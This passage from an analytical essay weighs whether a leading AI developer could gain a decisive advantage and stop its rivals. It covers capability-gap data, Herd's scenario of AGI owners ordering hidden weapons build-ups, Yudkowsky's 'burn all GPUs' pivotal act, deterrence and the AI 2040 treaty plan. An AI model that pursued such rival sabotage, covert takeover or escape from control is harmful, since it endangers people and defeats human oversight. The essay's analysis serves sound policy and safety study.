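A six-month lead could still matter a great deal. Davidson estimated that in a takeoff like the one in *AI 2027*, six months might be worth about six orders of magnitude in effective computing power, perhaps like having 1,000 times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast and much smarter. He accepted that Germany might be unable to catch up in time with Chinese AI that was six months old. But once the leader's software progress slowed, others would get AI nearly as good, and they could catch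 up if industry still had years of growth ahead.

Much of their remaining disagreement was about the physical economy. Davidson doubted that the leader could quickly do without companies such as ASML, the Dutch firm whose machines make the most advanced chips. He argued that ASML could refuse a bad offer, wait six months and deal with the second-best AI company. Kokotajlo thought a superintelligence could buy such a firm, hire away its staff or pay its suppliers to work for someone else. Davidson expected even these steps to take many months. He thought Kokotajlo's strongest point was that a leader might sabotage every other project and so keep its monopoly for years.

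Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace objected that economic size doesn't give control over a state with nuclear weapons. The American economy is about 15 times as large as Russia's and 1,000 times as large as North Korea's, yet the United States can't dominate either country. He thought nuclear deterrence would prevent a decisive advantage as long as it held. Davidson answered that a country that controlled most of the resources in space would dominate the long-run future even if it left Russia alone, and that a large technological lead might eventually let it disable another country's nuclear forces. But stopping rivals requires stopping all of them soon, including those with nuclear weapons, so deterrence is a much bigger obstacle to that than to growing rich in space.

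### Leads in earlier technology races

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom looked at several past races for strategically important technology and found that the runner-up was usually a few months to a few years behind. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite in October 1957, and the United States launched its own about four months later. In 1961 an American reached space, though not orbit, less than a month after Yuri Gagarin. The United States tested an atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union followed in August 1949.

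Bostrom concluded from such gaps that if takeoff lasts only days or weeks, two projects are unlikely to be going through it at the same time, because the runner-up will normally start too late. If takeoff lasts many years, several projects will probably be going through it at once.

The United States had an unusually long lead in nuclear weapons, even though Soviet spies were working inside its bomb project. Kokotajlo cites this as evidence that a leader can keep years of advantage despite serious leaks. With the spies' reports, the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium, build reactors and produce plutonium. An AI developer whose trained model is stolen has much less protection of this kind, because a thief with enough chips can run a copy at once.

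The American nuclear monopoly lasted four years, far less than the 30 that Kokotajlo thinks a great power needed for a decisive lead. But he was describing a lead in technology generally. A commenter on *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* distinguished a broad advantage, across many abilities, from a tall one, which is overwhelming but limited to a single important ability. The American monopoly was tall, and it gave less control than one might expect. In 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union still blockaded West Berlin.

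An AI lead might also be large but confined to one ability. A company could be far ahead in finding software flaws, for example, while its rivals matched it at everything else. Whether that lead would be decisive depends on how much an attacker could achieve with that one ability, so Barten's estimates for different kinds of attack would matter more than any general comparison of years.

### Leads between AI developers now

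Public rankings show leads much shorter than four years. According to Epoch AI, GPT-4 led the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. OpenAI's o1 had the second-longest lead, at a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the top place changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and that the median model held it for about seven weeks.

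These figures describe models, and a company can replace its own model without losing its lead. On Epoch AI's list of record-setting reasoning models, OpenAI held first place from September 2024 to the end of March 2025, with o1-mini and then o1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro then led for 16 days before OpenAI's o3 overtook it. Counting models therefore makes the companies look closer than they sometimes were, though the list also shows that a six-month lead can end quickly.

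According to the same Epoch page, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap in points can be converted roughly into time. In September 2026 Epoch AI's Jaeho Lee and Alexander Barry gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164 and GPT-5.6 Sol a score of 162. A two-point gap is about seven weeks of progress at that rate, but it is also within the margin of error, since Epoch's 90 per cent interval for o1 was nearly three points wide. The order also depends on the subject, and Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of Astra on software engineering.

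Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) also finds that the top models score close together in professional work. On tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning, as little as 3 percentage points separated the best 15 models.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, give some idea of how soon an ability reaches people outside the leading companies. In May 2026 Epoch AI found that since January the best of them had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months, or 8 points on its index. At the long-run rate of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months, so the closed models seem to have been improving faster than usual.

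The most detailed comparison of hacking ability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave models 70 short tasks in skills such as finding and exploiting flaws, and also had them carry out entire attacks on simulated networks. One of these attacks has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours.

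GLM-5.2, an open model released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, did about as well on the short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the longer attacks it matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for most of 2025. AISI puts less weight on the longer attacks because it has fewer of them, and it warns that the results don't measure abilities outside hacking.

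AISI also warned that open models might not soon match the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made in April. By October, Lee and Barry put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking. This gives little reason to think the gap is closing steadily, though it doesn't prove that the gap has widened again, because the two organisations use different tests.

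By Kokotajlo's standard, the seven-week gap between the leading companies would be decisive only if progress were more than 220 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, so it looks too small to be decisive in a gradual takeoff. The four-month gap between the best closed models and the open ones would be decisive at about 90 times, which is within Christiano's range. That gap could become decisive if progress reached the fast end of Christiano's forecast and the lead had not shrunk by then.

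These comparisons cover only models that outsiders could test. Kokotajlo expected the leaders to stop disclosing their progress, and a company that did so would look no better than its last release. Mythos Preview is a partial example, since Anthropic withheld it from the public but AISI was able to test it. The real lead could also be smaller than the ranking suggests, if the company in second place has an equally good model that it hasn't released. If companies reported the scores of their internal models, or let a body such as AISI test them during development, governments would know how long the leader's advantage actually was.

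## Stopping rivals when nobody has a decisive lead

If the leading AI companies stay only weeks or months apart, none of them is likely to be able to shut down the others. They would still have reasons to want to. If defences against a hostile AI fail, someone has to keep dangerous AI from spreading, which no one would have the power to do alone.

### If alignment works and AGI spreads

Seth Herd's *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) argues that a world where nobody has a decisive lead could end in disaster even if developers learn to align their AIs. Herd expects the first AGIs to follow the orders of whoever controls them, because obedience seems easier to train than good values and because the people who run AGI projects like power. The danger in his scenario comes from those people, so his argument doesn't need Yudkowsky's premise that somebody will build a misaligned AI.

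Herd assumes a fairly slow takeoff, in which no early AGI can make tiny robots that melt GPUs. To stop rivals, an AGI's owners would have to break into their computers and sabotage them, then monitor the world for new projects. The attempt might fail or escalate into a nuclear war. A company's leaders might not dare to try it. A government would be more willing, but its attempt would also be more likely to start a war.

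If nobody tries to stop rivals, more and more people will control self-improving AGIs. Herd fears that one of them will eventually tell an AGI to hide, build factories that copy themselves, and keep designing weapons until it can win. Better network security wouldn't help much if the work happened underground or far from Earth. He compares the situation to a single-round prisoner's dilemma with many players, where each gains by betraying the others whatever they do, and nobody can punish a traitor later. Since the first to attack probably wins, even owners who want peace have a reason not to wait.

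Herd notes that humanity has survived a similar standoff with nuclear weapons, but only nine states have them. If each owner of an AGI had a one in a thousand chance each year of ordering an attack, the chance of at least one attack in ten years would be about 9 per cent with nine owners and about 63 per cent with a hundred.

A commenter thought Herd had contradicted himself, because an attacker who wins must be able to keep anyone else from building an AI that would displace it. So if attacking first works, a well-meaning leader could stop rivals by the same means. If those means are too weak to stop rivals, no attacker can win for long either.

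Herd agreed that the same abilities serve both purposes, but replied that an act can succeed and still be bloody. He argued that decent people will put off such an act to avoid risking mass destruction, while someone more selfish may have much less trouble ordering it. The worst actor is therefore likely to move first and control the future.

His reply is good, but it changes the argument. Stopping rivals is still possible in a slow takeoff, but so dangerous that only a ruthless owner would try it. Most leaders would refuse an attempt with a 70 per cent chance of success and a 30 per cent chance of starting a nuclear war, but the more owners there are, the more likely it is that one of them would accept those odds.

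The commenter also leaves out the possibility that destroying the world is easier than taking control of it. Herd remarks that stopping explosions is harder than setting them off by surprise. At some stage, many owners might be able to kill most of humanity while none could stop the others from doing so. The need to stop rivals would be greatest then.

Whether such a stage exists depends on the offence-defence balance. Herd quotes Eli Tyre, who argues that people would need to stop rivals early if conflict between powerful AIs is decided by a technology that favours the attacker or the more intelligent side, and that a project can develop and use cheaply or quietly. This is more likely than it sounds, because attackers can choose whichever available technology suits them best.

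Two days after publishing, Herd added that the first groups to control AGI would probably try to stop their rivals before it spread, even if doing so was risky. He thought people could survive for a while with a handful of superintelligences under a few governments, but not indefinitely. He hopes the first leaders who discuss world politics with a superhuman AGI will see the danger. They could then declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of their AI to win over other governments, and use it to enforce the ban with as little force as possible. Several governments could do this together without any one project being far ahead, but they would have to agree while few governments have AGI.

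### How states would respond to a bid for dominance

Yudkowsky's examples of acts that would stop rivals have a limited aim, such as taking away the chips that dangerous AI needs. But a developer with enough hard power to do this could also dictate a new world order, so Christiano argues in disagreement 6 that existing states would correctly see that developer as a threat to their existence.

The developer could hardly reassure other governments. If its machines can find and destroy every advanced chip in the world, they can presumably find and destroy radar stations and missile launchers too. Governments would believe a promise to stop at the chips only as far as they trusted the company, its staff and its AI. They would have good reason to act before the company was ready, which would shorten whatever lead it had.

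Christiano thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard it would be to take over the world covertly and how effectively governments would respond. He thinks preferring a covert takeover to ordinary political influence requires extreme confidence about how governments work, and he doubts Yudkowsky can justify that confidence. He accepts that strict worldwide limits on computing would be an unusual political success by historical standards, but he gives them a much higher chance than Yudkowsky gives humanity of surviving.

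Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang develop a similar idea into a theory of deterrence in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They argue that if one state tried aggressively to dominate the world through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. Because every great power can expect this, none can safely try. They compare this with nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back because the other could retaliate.

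If they are right, a state's lead in AI gives it much less power to stop its rivals than the lead alone would suggest. But deterrence can also stop some dangerous projects, and it requires neither AGI nor a decisive lead. States could threaten one another's largest AI projects with means they already have.

Deterrence would work best against projects that are large, visible and owned by a government with something to lose. It would do much less to stop a small project that nobody has noticed, and such projects become a bigger problem as the cost of building a given AI falls. Deterrence could also fail by mistake, if a state wrongly concluded that a rival was about to succeed and attacked it, or noticed a real bid too late.

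Kokotajlo raised the same fear when he spoke to Lawfare in August 2026. He asked what China and Russia would think of an American company whose AIs were rapidly improving themselves. They might expect it to undermine their governments or assassinate their leaders. He considers a third world war the biggest problem of building superintelligence after loss of control and the concentration of power.

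### Many institutions instead of one act

Critch agrees with Yudkowsky that AGI could cause human extinction and that, if the world lets other AGI projects continue, one of them will probably build an unsafe system eventually. But he does not think it follows that the first safe project should destroy everyone else's hardware. Before a company has AGI, it will probably have other surprising abilities, which it can show to influential outsiders who did not believe they were possible. Those outsiders can then help bring in regulation.

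He also thinks the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A laboratory that means to attack its competitors has to hire people willing to violate property rights and national borders, and its managers then have to wonder whether those people will turn on the laboratory. Competitors learn of the plan as staff change jobs. Fearing for their own safety, they race harder and take more risks, so the plan would make careless rivals more careless and the leader less secure.

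Critch still wants the result, and his example in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes much more secure and a network of devices disables any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but he would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built and installed parts of it. He argues that trying the second approach is safer and more practical than relying on one laboratory, though he doesn't claim that the states and companies will manage to coordinate.

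Yudkowsky replied that the example sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the devices, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such measures are. Another participant asked what the system would do if it detected a rogue AI in China or Russia, and how often it would be wrong.

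Sharing the work among many institutions doesn't remove the need for force, but it does change who uses it. A government that inspects data centres in its own territory has legal authority, police and courts, and it frightens its neighbours less than a company that does the same thing everywhere. This still leaves the problem of what to do about a government that refuses to take part.

Rob Bensinger welcomed the idea of a pivotal process but was concerned about time. He expected that within a few years of some group working out how to build AGI, an AGI would destroy the world unless a pivotal act or process had been completed first. Careful projects already tend to be slower than careless ones, and he worried that extra steps and committees would slow them further. Assuming something does save the future, he put the chance that it would be a pivotal process at 2 to 5 per cent. Another participant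 gave planned pivotal acts about the same odds.

Such odds are personal guesses, but Bensinger's deadline is a fair test of Critch's idea. Ten governments that each need six months would take five years if each waited for the one before it, but six months if they all worked at once. Many institutions could therefore meet the deadline together if they can do most of the work separately and prepare before the danger is obvious.

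### How much AI a political solution needs

One commenter discussing Critch's ideas described a trade-off between technical and political ability. Either unlimited political power or the ability to build an aligned superintelligence in a basement would be enough on its own, but any realistic plan needs some of each. The more agreement there is, the less powerful the AI has to be.

An agreement to limit AI may need very little help from AI. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) examines several possible agreements under pessimistic assumptions and finds that states look able to verify one another's compliance with many of them without speculative advances in technology, and with some using existing hardware. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) suggest that the United States and China could simply give auditors comprehensive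 access to the major AI companies.

The drawbacks of an agreement would be mostly political and economic. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their treaty would give up America's lead in AI, might reveal sensitive information to inspectors and would impose costs on industry and financial markets, but they consider racing towards superintelligence riskier.

In Yudkowsky's point 7, an AI has to do something that people could not do for themselves. But people already know how to write a treaty, inspect a building and count chips. They lack the will, and it isn't obvious that creating it would take an AI far past the danger threshold. Frightening but survivable incidents or convincing demonstrations by weaker systems might create it. If they did, the premise that no safe tool exists would no longer matter, even if it were true.

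But an agreement made today also has to last, and falling training costs make cheating easier. If better algorithms keep cutting costs by two thirds each year, a forbidden system that costs $10 billion to train now would cost about $170,000 after ten years, and no inspectors could find everyone able to pay that. If the agreement slowed progress so that the cost fell by only one third each year, the system would still cost about $170 million. A treaty that limits chips but lets algorithms improve freely may therefore delay forbidden systems by only a few years.

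### The *AI 2040* plan

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is the most detailed public attempt to work out how a joint route might go. Kokotajlo's group wrote it as a recommendation, whereas its earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, was a forecast. In the new scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They follow Plan A, which Kokotajlo compared with four alternatives when he spoke to Lawfare.

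| Plan | What the United States does with its own AI | What it does about China |
|---|---|---|
| **D** | Races as fast as possible | Tries to win the race |
| **C** | Slows by a few months for safety | Keeps its lead |
| **B** | Slows by a few months for safety | Slows China against its will, with anything from strict export controls to military strikes |
| **A** | Develops AI cautiously and in the open | Makes a deal that both sides can verify |
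| **S** | Shuts development down | Makes a deal to shut it down everywhere |

Plan B comes closest to the rival-stopping act Yudkowsky describes, but a government would carry it out, possibly without AGI. Plan C relies on a modest lead. Kokotajlo puts the American lead over China at about six months, so American companies could spend a few months on safety and still be ahead. That would not be enough if the safety problem took years to solve.

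Plan A deliberately gives up the lead. Inspectors from several countries would watch all new data centres that train AI or do AI research, and the results would be public. Data centres that only answer customers' questions would stay private, but their hardware would make training very inefficient. Publishing the research would let each side see whether the other was cheating, and let outside scientists debate whether a training method was safe. It would also help companies in other countries catch up, which Plan A treats as a benefit because it considers a monopoly on AI nearly as dangerous as a loss of control.

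Under Plan A, several actors watch one another instead of one actor stopping everyone else. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI if the present race continues. Even so, he doesn't want the leader to use its AI to end the race by force.

The Plan A team does not expect such a deal to hold reliably. In the comments on Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction For and Reactions to Plan A*, someone writing for the team gave about a 50 per cent chance that the deal would collapse or badly degrade before 2040. They also gave about a 10 per cent chance that a secret project would match top human experts by then without being caught, because such a project would have only about a thirtieth of the computing power that leading laboratories had before the deal.

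The deal's collapse could be worse than having had no deal, because the world would have built many more chips in the meantime. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that ten times as much computing power makes AI research about three times as fast, and a hundred times as much makes it ten times as fast. If the last stretch to superintelligence would have taken a year at the start of the deal, it would take about five weeks with a hundred times the computing power. The plan therefore includes a fail-safe that would let the parties easily destroy the new data centres if the deal broke down. Kokotajlo thinks the deal could work without this, but at greater risk.

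The plan's openness is also a weakness. One commenter on its launch argued that researchers would probably discover and publish an algorithm so efficient that superintelligence could run on modest hardware, and wanted governments to forbid sharing such methods. Another participant asked what would happen if American and Chinese officials both knew the method, since each government could then secretly run its own superintelligence and the deal would rest on their fear of misalignment. Others replied that most progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing power, and that Plan A does try to slow such progress. If superintelligence can run on modest hardware, the plan is much weaker, but so is any treaty that relies on monitoring data centres.

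Other critics doubt that the United States and China could reach an agreement. Mowshowitz reports the argument that China might accept equality in AI but would never sign a deal that made American superiority permanent, while the United States would insist on staying ahead. He answers that peace treaties often contain concessions that looked impossible before they were signed. A country with a six-month lead also gives up less by accepting equality than a country with a decisive lead does. So although a small lead makes it hard to stop rivals by force, it may make it easier to reach an agreement with them.

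The authors are not confident that anyone will follow their advice. Rodriguez and Cox report that they give Plan A or something like it a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening, and that Kokotajlo sees about a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe even if it does. Together, these figures imply a roughly 4 to 17 per cent chance that the world adopts such a plan and avoids catastrophe. That is low for anyone who thinks humanity's survival depends on a deal, though it is consistent with Christiano's view that politics offers better odds than Yudkowsky's route.

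### Attempts to slow AI in 2026

Political interest grew quickly in the second half of 2026. On 28 July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to support international work on ways to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Choussat and Khoja report that OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the message. Kokotajlo found this very encouraging, because he had thought the companies' policy was more or less Plan D.

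In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination across the industry and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for other companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. Evaluators could show governments more accurately how far ahead each company is. But they cannot stop a competitor that refuses to let them in, and the other two measures depend on companies and governments that had not agreed to them.

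Later that month the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the talks would begin by November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), the American Treasury secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also expected them to set up a direct channel to alert each other to serious incidents.

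This is far less than Plan A, and some experts think it should stay that way. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend a modest exchange of technical practices instead of anything like arms control. The exchange would cover only shared dangers such as cyber attacks, misuse in weapons and unreliable AI, and would exclude export controls. A narrow exchange is easier to begin, but it would not slow a company that was about to build a dangerous system.

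Trump and Xi disagreed about going further when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*, Xi called for closer coordination to keep AI under human control, while Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist" regulation and would not allow it. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* describes a warm meeting with fresh friction over American restrictions on advanced chips. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports one result, an agreement that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI. That is broader than the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, but it does not limit how strong anyone may make AI.

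These events weaken but don't refute the premise that there is no other way. More than a thousand employees of leading AI companies, and two of the companies, now say publicly that governments may need to slow AI down, which few would have predicted in 2022. The American and Chinese governments have a reason to talk and a channel for emergencies. But neither has accepted a limit on training, and the American president has rejected the kind of rule that an agreement would need. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the Group of 20 summit in Miami in December. An agreement there to let auditors into each other's AI companies would be much stronger evidence against Yudkowsky's pessimism than another promise to share information.
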